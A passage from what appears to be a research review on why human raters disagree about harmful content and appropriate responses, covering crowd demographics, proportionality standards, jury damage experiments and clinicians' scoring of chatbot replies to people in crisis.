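Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to ratings of AI-generated images by people from 30 groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision when compared with the trained raters, but they separated violations from harmless images about as well as other groups. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the likelihood of a violation did not rise consistently from grade 1 to grade 3. Black groups scored lowest on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the trained raters, possibly because the guidelines covered harms that the rest of the crowd overlooked.

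The researchers also used Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, with the rest of the crowd as the reference. Monotonic precision was lower among LGBTQ+ raters and raters for whom religion was important. Raters aged 18 to 24 were the most responsive on the two measures combined, perhaps because they knew the slang used on the sites the comments came from.

A low score means that a group's grades do not track the chosen reference, not that the group was careless or wrong. Harsh grading can also lower the score. Suppose rater A has the precisions in the example above, and rater B grades every case one step higher than A, except those A already gave the top grade. If A uses the two highest grades equally often, B scores about 0.38, compared with 0.70 for A, although B never reverses A's order. Mishra and colleagues meant their measures to reward people for using the whole scale, so the measures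 do not fully separate responsiveness from harshness.

### How much identity explains

Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether raters' harshness depends on whom a comment targets. They fitted separate models to comments about Black people and comments about white people, and compared the results for 4,276 workers who had rated both. For equally hateful comments, the typical Black rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring ratings were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, enough to raise a 50% chance to 59%. For the typical white rater, the odds ratio was 0.97.

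Liberal, non-religious, female and queer raters also tended to find more hate in comments about Black people than conservative, Christian, male and straight raters did. Income and education made no significant difference. But people within each group varied widely, and for most individuals Sachdeva and colleagues could not distinguish the lean from zero, which is unsurprising with only 26 comments per rater. They note that Sap and colleagues (2022) found similar links between raters' identities and their toxicity ratings, and connected these links to the raters' beliefs.

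DICES, a dataset of conversations with a Google chatbot, has far more ratings per case. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) reports that 112 crowd workers from ten race and gender groups each rated the same 350 conversations. Earlier research on these ratings found that white men were more likely to call a conversation safe, and that Latinx and multiracial raters called more conversations unsafe.

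The rule for combining answers may have made such differences look larger. Raters checked each conversation for five problems, such as misinformation and unfair bias, and a single "yes" meant a rating of unsafe. If one rater says yes to each problem 5% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the five answers are independent, the first will rate 23% of conversations unsafe and the second 41%.

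Movva and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings correlated with GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups of the same race and gender. Race and gender were therefore weak predictors of how well a person's ratings matched GPT-4's. This is indirect evidence about disagreement between people, because two raters can match GPT-4 equally well and still disagree with each other.

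*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of personal traits more directly. One hundred people each rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded 10 demographic traits and 21 psychological measures for each person, including measures of values and empathy.

| What the statistical model included | Share of variation in ratings explained |
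|---|---|
| Features of the prompts, such as child harm or criminal activity | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |

People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity by themselves had no significant effect.

Raters' traits explained at most 7% of the variation in grades. This figure understates their importance, because much of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which a rater's traits cannot explain. If, for example, consistent differences in how harshly raters grade made up 20% of the total variation, traits alone would explain about an eighth of those differences, and traits together with their combinations would explain about a third.

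The higher figure is less reliable, because Li and colleagues used 24 predictors for only 100 raters. Even 24 irrelevant predictors would, on average, account for about a quarter of the steady differences between that many raters. Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from the 0-to-100 scale, since Coyle's clinicians differed far more on such a scale than on five named grades.

Demographic traits are therefore useful for finding out whether a group sees a harm that others miss, but they are a poor guide to how a particular person grades. A later section covers models that predict individual raters' grades.

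### Raters' own explanations

Raters' written comments can show reasoning that their scores alone do not. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analyzed 5,372 comments that raters wrote while judging 1,000 AI-generated images. The 637 raters came from the same kinds of demographic groups as those in Mishra and colleagues' image data. The form offered fixed categories of harm, such as bias, violence and sexual content, and the comments were optional.

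Many raters gave reasons that fitted none of the categories. Some found an image frightening or sad but not violent. Others treated technical flaws as harm. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a distorted face in a different image as harmless. The instructions told raters to give priority to the image, but some judged the request behind it. A racist request that produced an innocent picture could therefore get a high grade from one rater and a low grade from another, even if they agreed about both the request and the picture.

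Raters' grades also depend on whose harm they consider. The researchers asked separately how harmful each image was to the rater and how harmful other people would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters averaged 1.09 for themselves and 1.23 for others, and white raters averaged 0.70 and 1.04. The gap between the two groups was 0.39 on the first question and 0.19 on the second. If raters are asked only "How harmful is this?", each has to decide whose harm to grade, and the apparent difference between groups depends on what they decide.

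Seeing one's own group in an image did not seem to explain such patterns. Men's ratings for themselves and for others differed more than women's did, and this gender difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. The result contrasts with Sachdeva and colleagues' finding for hate speech, but the two studies measured different things. Belonging to a group can also make someone more lenient. For one image whose prompt contained a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater chose "safe" and every other rater chose "unsafe."

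The comments show what reasons raters gave, but not how common each reason was, because a third of the raters wrote no comments, while 14% wrote more than 20 each and produced over a third of the total. The researchers used GPT-4o to label moral reasoning in the comments, and found that comments about care, equality and purity were associated with higher harm ratings. Those labels are unreliable, because GPT-4o had missed more than half of the examples in every moral category when tested against trained human labelers.

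### Error or a difference of view

Li and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as a signal of how people with different values understand harm. Much of it could instead come from inattention or unclear instructions. There is evidence for both explanations.

Random clicking doesn't easily explain the patterns in Mishra and colleagues' results. If Black raters had low agreement with the rest of the crowd because they were inattentive, they should have had low agreement with the trained raters too. Carelessness also doesn't easily explain Sachdeva and colleagues' results, because the study compared how the same people rated comments about different targets.

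But these patterns explain only a small part of the disagreement, and some of the rest may come from confusion or mistakes rather than people's values. Wang and colleagues found 168 comments that expressed confusion, such as not being able to tell what an image showed. These were about 3% of the comments, but confused raters may often not have mentioned it. In Li and colleagues' data, each person rated each prompt only once, so we can't tell whether an unusual rating was a considered opinion or a slip.

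Repeat ratings by the same person can help separate error from lasting differences between raters. Half the average squared difference between a rater's two grades for the same case estimates the variance due to error. Half the average squared difference between two raters' grades for the same case estimates the variance due to error and lasting differences combined. If the average squared difference is 0.5 for the same rater and 1.2 for two raters, the estimated variances are 0.25 and 0.60. Lasting differences then account for 0.35 of the 0.60, or 58%.

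In Kolochowski and colleagues' study of suicide risk, psychotherapists differed from each other on about 42% of the vignettes and from their own earlier grades on about 31%. By a rough calculation from these estimates, each therapist's own inconsistency would produce about three-quarters of the disagreement. The true share may be higher, because therapists who remembered their first answers would look more consistent than they were.

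However, attentive raters can be inconsistent too. In the Rasch example, rater A would give the middle case the same grade twice only 40% of the time, even with full attention. Attentive raters mostly change their grades on cases near the line between two grades, but careless raters also change them on clear cases, so including clear test cases can help identify careless raters.

Having raters grade the same case again can't separate a misunderstanding from a difference in values, because both tend to last. A rater who thinks "self-harm" excludes self-injury will probably still think so next week. To tell them apart, researchers can clarify the wording and collect new grades, or ask raters for their reasons. Those reasons may concern definitions, as in Lyu and colleagues' pilot, or a deeper difference, as with psychiatrists who work from different clinical frameworks.

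| Test | Carelessness | Unclear instructions | Difference of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person grades the case again | The grade often changes, even on clear cases | The grade usually stays the same | The grade usually stays the same |
| The developer clarifies the wording | Little change | The raters move closer together | The raters still differ |
| The rater explains the grade | The rater notices the mistake | The rater turns out to have answered a different question | The rater defends the grade |

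Repeat ratings need not add much work. If Li and colleagues had shown each person 15 of the 150 prompts a second time, they would have obtained 1,500 pairs of ratings with 10% more work.

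## Agreement on how strong the response should be

People who agree on how bad a post is can still disagree about what to do with it. They may differ on whether warning labels work or on what makes a response proportionate.

### Three standards of proportionality

The blame standard matches the response to how badly someone behaved. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) discusses this standard for punitive damages, the money a court makes a wrongdoer pay on top of compensating the victim. The paper suggests that the standard depends mainly on the wrongdoer's state of mind and the harm they caused or were likely to cause.

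The prevention standard is about consequences. A stronger response is justified as long as the extra harm it prevents outweighs its extra cost.

The least-restrictive standard, familiar from human rights law, favors the mildest measure that achieves a legitimate aim.

Suppose a woman posts a home remedy for children's fevers. She believes it works, but it is poisonous. If the platform leaves the post alone, ten children will be poisoned. A warning label would cut that to seven, showing the post to far fewer people would cut it to two, and removing the post would prevent every case.

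| Standard | Reasoning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | She made an honest mistake and deserves little or no punishment | Add a label |
| Least restrictive | The aim is to prevent at least three-quarters of the poisonings, and showing the post to fewer people is the mildest measure that does so | Reduce its audience |
| Prevention | Removal prevents two more poisonings, which matters more than keeping one false post online | Remove it |

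The facts and the severity of the harm are the same in every row. If the woman knew the remedy was poisonous and was selling it, the blame standard would call for removal and probably a ban, while the other two standards' answers for this post would not change. The least-restrictive answer also depends on the platform's aim. If the aim is to prevent all poisonings, removal is the only response that would meet it.

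A rating form that asks simply for "the appropriate response" leaves each rater to choose a standard. When the question is about punishment, people seem to choose blame. Under the prevention standard, a penalty should depend on how often wrongdoers get caught, because a company that pays for only one injury in four has too little reason to prevent the other three. Sunstein and colleagues give the usual economic rule:

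total damages = harm / probability that the wrongdoer has to pay

If damages are raised to offset the chance that a wrongdoer won't have to pay, a $100,000 injury with a one-in-four chance of payment leads to a total of $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes two experiments that tested whether people think this way. In one, participants set punitive damages for the same wrongdoing, and their awards did not change with the chance of detection. In the other, a strong majority rejected judges' decisions to lower penalties because detection was likely, and people also rejected government decisions to raise penalties because detection was unlikely. If a platform punished some kinds of spam more heavily because they are hard to detect, many users would probably think it unfair.

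The blame standard gives little guidance for the running example, because a distressed person who asks about a medicine has done nothing wrong. The choice between asking about the user's safety (rung 2) and withholding part of the answer (rung 3) depends on how much harm each prevents and how intrusive each is. Much of the research on whether people agree about responses is about punishment, so it is a better guide to content moderation than to chatbots that help people in crisis.

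### Inform, reduce or remove

In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) asked 500 US crowd workers what platforms should do about 368 news articles. Facebook's algorithms had flagged just over half of the articles as possibly worth fact-checking. The rest were popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. The researchers aimed to collect 54 ratings for each article, 18 each from liberals, conservatives and people who fitted neither group.

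Raters first searched the web for evidence about the article. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how misleading it was and how harmful it would be if people were misinformed about its topic. Finally, they chose any combination of three actions, or none. "Inform" meant showing a "misleading" icon next to the article. "Reduce" meant moving it down in social media feeds and to the second page of search results. "Remove" meant not showing it at all.

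As a group, the raters treated the actions as steps from milder to stronger. Whenever a majority wanted to reduce an article's audience, a majority also wanted to label it. This was true whichever option the form listed first, although support for reducing the audience rose from 25% to 29% when that option came first.

| | Inform | Reduce | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ratings in favor | 34% | 27% | 12% |
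| Articles on which a majority was in favor | 104 | 70 | 12 |
| Articles with 30–70% in favor | 146 | 110 | Not given |
| Average dissent from the majority, all articles | 24% | 21% | 11% |
| Average dissent where the majority wanted the action (calculated) | 31% | 34% | 38% |

On 146 articles (40% of the total), between 30% and 70% of raters supported adding a label. At least 30% of raters would therefore object whether or not the platform labeled them.

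When a majority of raters wanted a platform to act on an article, dissent was highest for removal, the strongest action. Average dissent across all articles is lowest for removal, but most of that agreement is about leaving articles up. A platform that never removed anything would go against 11.85% of raters on average, while one that always followed the majority would go against 11.05%. The two policies differ only on the 12 articles that a majority wanted to remove, and the gap implies that an average of about 62% of raters supported removing those articles and 38% dissented. The same calculation gives 34% dissent for reducing and 31% for informing. Only one article had more than 70% support for removal.

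With about 54 raters per article, chance also affects which side wins a close vote. If exactly half of all possible raters wanted a label, the share in a random sample of 54 could easily be anywhere from 37% to 63%. A new panel might well have reached a different decision on the 62 articles with 40–60% support for a label.

These splits are easy to miss in general opinion surveys. Atreja and colleagues cite a poll in which the vast majority of Americans, including 67% of strong Republicans, wanted platforms to try to reduce the spread of misinformation. People can support that policy and still disagree about which articles it should cover.

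Politics explains some of the disagreement. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how many articles they wanted platforms to act on, but they differed in which ones. For sources with no known political leaning, the shares of liberals and conservatives who wanted an action correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.80 for sources that favored conservatives and 0.55 to 0.68 for those that favored liberals.

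However, people on each side also disagreed with one another. About 18 to 20% of liberals disagreed with the liberal majority on informing and reducing, while 21 to 24% of all raters disagreed with the overall majority. Separate panels for each side would therefore remove only a small part of the disagreement.

### Predicting the response from misleadingness and harm

Atreja and colleagues also tested whether the average ratings of misleadingness (M) and harm (H) could predict what share of raters wanted each action. For removal, their formula is:

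log odds of removal = −5.26 + 0.73 × M + 0.24 × H

The predicted share is 50% when the log odds are zero. One extra point of misleadingness counts about three times as much as one extra point of harm, and no article with a misleadingness score below about 5 reaches a majority for removal. The formulas for the milder actions also include the product of the two scores. An article with a misleadingness score of 4 and a harm score of 3 would get a label. If the harm score were 5, the platform would also reduce the article's audience.

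The predictions matched the majority's choice on all but 9 articles for informing, 18 for reducing and 5 for removing. Most of those votes were close, so following the formulas instead of the majority would raise average dissent by less than half a percentage point. A platform could therefore ask raters only about the content and leave the choice of action to a formula.

But the test was easy to pass. The same people gave the ratings and chose the actions, and they were instructed to choose an action "based on your answers to the last two questions." Atreja and colleagues recognize that asking for the ratings first may have strengthened the link, and they suggest using separate groups of raters in future. The formulas also predict group averages, which can follow a simple rule even when individuals' choices don't.

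For one article, fewer raters wanted removal than their ratings of misleadingness and harm would predict. A satirical website had invented a quotation from Bill Clinton, and raters gave the article an average of 6.0 for misleadingness and 4.0 for harm. From those scores, the formula predicts that about half would want to remove it, but only 38% did. Some raters may have been more lenient because the article was meant as a joke, in which case they were also considering intent.

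### Shared outrage and erratic awards

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports an experiment about lawsuits against companies. People largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but not on how much money it should pay.

The same researchers describe the design in their 1997 paper. They recruited 899 jury-eligible people in Texas and gave each of them ten short accounts of customers suing companies over injuries. In every account, the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was from 0 to 6, a second rated how much the company deserved punishment on the same scale, and a third set punitive damages in dollars.

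The researchers then used a computer to form random "juries" of 12 people and took the median answer of each jury. They assigned whole sets of cases to two independent sets of juries and calculated the correlation between the results. *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports how much of the variation in individual answers came from differences between cases.

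| | Outrage | Punishment | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation due to the case, individual answers | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| The same, after converting each person's answers to ranks | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between juries of 12 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between juries of 30 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The high figures for outrage and punishment are for juries, not individuals. The share of variation due to the case is in effect the reliability of one person's answer, and both 0.29 and 0.49 are poor on Koo and Li's scale. Juries are more reliable mostly because they combine 12 answers. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts reliabilities of 0.83, 0.92 and 0.43 for averages of 12 people's answers, close to the study's results for medians.

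The wide range of cases also raised these figures. The average jury rating for punishment ran from 0.46 for the mildest case to 5.14 for the worst.

Demographic groups ranked the cases in almost the same order. Average punishment ratings correlated at 0.97 between men and women and at 0.98 between Black and white participants. Women wanted slightly more punishment than men, by 0.37 points. As with the national rankings of harmful content, these correlations are between averages, so they don't show that individuals agreed.

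### The missing reference point

The dollar awards were erratic largely because people had no common idea of what a given sum meant. Psychologists have long known about a similar problem with judgments of loudness. People asked to rate sounds with any number from zero up do so fairly consistently if the experimenter first plays a standard sound and says, for example, that its loudness is 10. The rating of the standard sound is called the modulus. Without one, people make up their own. One person may rate two sounds 200 and 500, while another rates them 10 and 25. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud as the first, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

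Punitive damages also have no standard reference amount to scale from. For the case with the highest punishment rating, the middle 95% of the simulated juries' awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million. Converting each person's awards to ranks removes differences in how people use the dollar scale, and the share of variation due to the case then rises from 0.06 to 0.51. Participants mostly agreed on which companies should pay more, but disagreed widely about how much more.

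Sunstein and colleagues suggest asking juries for a punishment rating and using a formula to convert it into dollars. In the median case, a formula fitted to the typical awards in their data cut the error in estimating the whole sample's median award by about half. But somebody still has to decide how much money each rating is worth. The formula could be based on what the public would award or on what experts think a penalty would achieve, and the two could give very different sums.

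Most graded-response systems avoid the worst of this problem because they offer a short list of named actions. The problem can still arise when raters choose the length of a suspension, because "a long ban" may mean a week to one moderator and a year to another. Showing every rater the same example, such as a post that led to a seven-day ban, would give them a shared reference point, or modulus.

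People also consider different facts when they choose a penalty than when they judge conduct. In some cases, the researchers varied how badly the customer was hurt while keeping the company's conduct the same. With the more severe injury, outrage did not change, punishment ratings rose slightly, and the average award rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. Making the company larger had no significant effect on outrage or punishment ratings, but it nearly doubled the average award, from $526,000 to $1.01 million. Participants apparently thought a large company needed a bigger fine to be punished equally. Similarly, a ban on posting is a much harsher penalty for someone who earns a living from posting than for someone who hardly ever posts.

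How strong a response people choose also depends on which other cases they see. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade describe a test with 114 people and two cases, one about a child seriously hurt because of a faulty safety cap and the other about business fraud. People who judged only one case set a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. People who judged both together set medians of $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. Part of the original gap may have come from the compensation mentioned in each case, which was $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud. Still, seeing the other case reversed the order. Similarly, moderators who review only financial scams could treat them more harshly than moderators who also review violent threats.

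Real juries may be more consistent than the experiment suggests. *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010) presents evidence that punitive awards in actual trials depend mainly on how much compensation the jury awarded. In the experiment, compensation was always $200,000, so participants couldn't use it to tell the cases apart. Sunstein and colleagues had already acknowledged that such anchors could make awards more predictable, but they argued that an arbitrary anchor still produces an arbitrary penalty. Exxon funded their experiment and had an interest in showing that juries were erratic, because it faced punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers say the company bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions.

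### Relative blame

Some legal scholars think that people agree more about punishment than differences in actual sentences suggest. Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, argue that people of different backgrounds and cultures share detailed intuitions about core wrongs, namely physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions. Their participants agreed closely when ranking 24 crime scenarios.

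This agreement is about relative blame. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, Robinson accepts that people don't agree on the specific sentence for each case. But he argues that ranking the cases by blame nearly determines the sentences, because many distinguishable cases have to be spread across a limited number of meaningfully different punishments.

That argument works only if people also agree on the ends of the scale and the spacing between cases. Suppose two judges rank ten crimes in the same order, but one thinks the worst deserves 10 years in prison and the other thinks 40. If both space their sentences evenly from zero, the second judge's prison sentences will all be four times as long as the first's. The jurors who had no modulus had the same problem.

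In *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism*, Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) offer a rival account in which social and cognitive mechanisms explain why people sometimes agree about punishment and sometimes don't. In a follow-up, *A Core of Agreement* (2010), they object that the method for finding the "core" leaves out what cultures disagree about, such as which acts count as rape, theft or murder. They quote Robinson and two coauthors as explaining that the 24 scenarios relied only on principles already known to have near-unanimous support. High agreement on those scenarios is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how far people agree on contested cases. In *Realism, Punishment & Reform*, Jones, Robinson and Kurzban reply that the critics misunderstood their views.

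The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. *Disagreements about Justice* (Robinson, 2013) presents two studies suggesting that agreement breaks down as cases move away from the core and depend more on culture, personal values and experience. Robinson adds that some apparent disagreement is about the facts of an ambiguous case, and some arises because certain people are harsher in general. People who rate online content disagree for similar reasons.

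For content moderation, the critics' point matters more. Most people would probably rate a death threat as more serious than a rude joke, but that agreement does not help with the hard cases, which are posts that one person reads as a threat and another as a joke.

### Severity and response on the same cases

One might expect people to agree more about how bad something is than about what to do. Testing this requires both judgments for the same cases, which few studies have. Jiang and colleagues' survey of harmful content doesn't allow this comparison because it measured severity partly by fines.

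| Study | Agreement on severity, risk or blame | Agreement on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and colleagues, injury lawsuits | 0.29 for outrage | 0.49 for punishment ratings, 0.06 for dollar awards |
| Lyu and colleagues, messages to a chatbot | 0.51 for severity | 0.59 for whether to give crisis resources |
| Kim and colleagues, prompts about disability | 0.43 to 0.56 across three scales, one for harm to the person | The same range, which includes scales for urgency and legal consequences |
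| Coyle, suicide risk vignettes | Differences between clinicians explained 14% of the variation in risk grades | Differences between clinicians explained 33% of the variation in admission decisions |
| Atreja and colleagues, news articles | No figure for harm ratings | 11 to 24% average dissent |

The figures use different measures, so only figures in the same row can be meaningfully compared, and even those comparisons have problems. In Lyu and colleagues' pilot, the severity scale had five levels, while the question about crisis resources was yes or no. The lawsuit experiment measured outrage at the company's conduct. That outrage hardly depended on how badly the customer was hurt, so it is closer to a measure of blame than of severity. Coyle's percentages measure how much consistent differences between clinicians mattered, but not how inconsistent each clinician's own answers were.

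Despite these problems, the table gives little support to the idea that people generally agree more about severity than about the response. In the lawsuit experiment, people agreed more about punishment than about outrage when they rated both on seven-point scales, and this held after the researchers converted the answers to ranks. In Lyu and colleagues' pilot, agreement on crisis resources was about as high as agreement on severity. People clearly disagreed more about the response than about severity when they had to name a sum of money, and clinicians probably did too when they had to decide whether a borderline patient needed a hospital bed.

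How the response question is worded and structured therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether raters are judging severity or response. A developer whose raters disagree about responses could first check whether they understand the options the same way and use the same standard of proportionality. In the example of the poisonous remedy, three raters who agree on every fact would choose three different actions. Naming the standard in the question could lead them to choose the same action without changing anyone's view of the harm.

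## Clinicians' ratings of chatbot replies to people in crisis

A clinician who scores a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis has to judge how much danger the user is in and whether the reply suits that danger. When two clinicians give the same reply different scores, they may disagree about the severity, the response, or both.

Two 2026 studies of such scores found very different levels of agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that two psychiatrists gave a reply the same score only about a third of the time. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. The studies used different raters and asked them different questions, and the difference in questions may matter more.

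### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of harm a chatbot could do, from supporting suicidal thoughts to punishing someone for symptoms of ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message, producing 360 replies.

Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales together and comparing practice scores. Each then scored the replies alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the ICC for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score.

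| Factor | ICC, one rater | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
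| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, which is poor on Cicchetti's scale. The pooled ICC for all eight factors is 0.27, while the average of the eight separate ICCs is 0.21. The pooled figure is probably higher because it also counts the raters' agreement that the replies did better on some factors than on others, such as better on harm than on boundaries.

By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of 11 such raters would bring the pooled reliability to 0.80. Reaching the same level would take 10 raters for active listening and 42 for boundaries.

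### Low variation between replies

The coefficients are low partly because most of the replies were good. The average score was 3.9 out of 5 overall and above 4.3 on both harm factors, so the psychiatrists had few bad replies to distinguish from the rest. If the standard deviation of the replies' true severity had been twice as large and the raters had disagreed just as much, the ICC for severity of harm would have been about 0.48 instead of 0.19.

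Each pair of raters gave the same score only 32 to 38% of the time, while people picking 3, 4 or 5 at random would match 33% of the time. Low variation among the replies can't explain this. If the replies were much alike, three raters who used the scale in the same way should have given them similar scores.

Many of the mismatches arose because some raters gave higher scores overall than others. Rater A scored higher than rater C 52% of the time and lower 15% of the time. The gap was largest for boundaries, where rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2. When one rater gives nearly every reply the same score, raters can't agree on which replies are better, so this alone would keep the ICC for boundaries low.

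Rater C's scores for boundaries hardly depended on rater A's. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Alpha can also be negative when one rater consistently scores lower or higher than the others. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 2 and the other two give every reply a 4. Alpha for evenly spaced grades would be about −0.5, even though no rater reversed another's order. Alpha is negative here because it compares the differences between scores for the same reply, which always come from different raters, with the differences between scores drawn from the whole dataset, which sometimes come from the same rater. The ICC for boundaries is slightly above zero,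 which suggests that the psychiatrists' orderings agreed weakly.

### Three clinical outlooks

After the scoring, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided active harm. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. Rater C stressed that a reply can suit one cultural community and be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows almost nothing about the person reading it.

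The scores only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the disagreement comes from coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks and that more training would not remove it.

In the rubric in the paper's appendix, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Rater C's average of 4.73 therefore means that C considered the replies less harmful than any other rater did. One passage in the paper contradicts the rubric by treating a high score on the harm factors as a sign of more harm, which would mean that C thought the replies were both more dangerous and less adequate than the other psychiatrists did. C is unlikely to have used the scale backwards, because the rating screen showed the full descriptions, and a reversed 4.73 would mean that C thought a typical reply was likely to cause death or irreversible harm.

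Rater C thought the replies were rarely dangerous but often lacked warmth and clear statements of what a chatbot can't do. This view is coherent, but it differs from the one the passage describes. Rater B gave the worst harm scores, possibly because B counted driving someone away as a harm. Since C was the most lenient psychiatrist on harm and the strictest on boundaries and empathy, a single correction for each rater's harshness would make some scores less accurate. A Rasch model would need a separate harshness term for each rater on each factor.

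Some of the disagreement about boundaries may come from the rubric. In the interviews, rater C reported giving a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The rubric's description of a 4 includes both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. Its description of a 2 includes both the lack of a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI therefore partly fits both descriptions.

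Jafari and colleagues reject the idea that anyone misunderstood the rubric. Rater C's reason for being strict was that the chatbot can't determine how isolated a user is or what help they can reach. Both explanations could be right. The rubric didn't specify which half of the description counted for more, so each psychiatrist decided according to their own outlook.

Missing context also contributed to the disagreement. Rater B explained that scoring a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine a different person. Two psychiatrists with the same outlook could therefore score the same reply differently.

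With only three raters, nobody can separate the effect of a psychiatrist's outlook from that of other individual differences. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and check whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest. It would also have them score some replies twice to measure how consistent each psychiatrist is. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once.

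If the outlooks explain the scores, adding raters won't settle which outlook is right. The three psychiatrists' average score for boundaries was 3.2. A large panel would give a stable average of about 2.5 if three-quarters of its members scored like rater C, and about 3.7 if none did, so whoever recruits the panel decides whether the typical reply passes.

### Disagreement about suicide and self-harm

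Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the replies where safety mattered most. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67.

| Harm the reply might do | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.60 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.60 |
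| Supporting self-harm | 0.57 |
| Colluding with delusions | 0.56 |
| The other six kinds | 0.46 to 0.50 |

Clinicians disagreed very slightly more about replies on hallucinations (0.602) than about replies on suicide (0.598). The difference between suicide and ADHD, which had the least disagreement of the ten categories, was statistically significant (p = 0.022). But the biggest gaps among ten categories will often look significant by chance.

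The ten most disputed replies are better evidence. Seven were about suicide or self-harm, although only a fifth of all the replies were. Jafari and colleagues suggest this is because psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and differ on how directive a chatbot should be. Or the replies about suicide may have varied more in quality. If most replies about ADHD deserved close to a 5, psychiatrists would have had little reason to score them differently.

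### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians rate the simulated conversations described in the first section, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). The rating form had 30 items, each about a specific behavior, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety. The answers determined a rating of best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm on each of five dimensions.

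| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six psychologists, counselors and therapists from one company |
| What they rated | Single replies | Conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Scale | Five grades on each of eight factors | Three grades, or "not relevant," on each of five dimensions |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
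| Pairs of ratings that matched | 34% | 83% |
| Alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Two raters are more likely to match when they have fewer categories to choose from, but that explains little of this gap. Two people choosing at random among Bentley and colleagues' four ratings, in the same proportions as the clinicians, would match 28% of the time.

The mix of cases probably did more to raise alpha. About 34% of the ratings were "suboptimal," 31% "best practice" and 24% "high potential for harm," so good and bad conduct were both common. The psychiatrists' coefficients were lower because there were few bad replies for them to rate.

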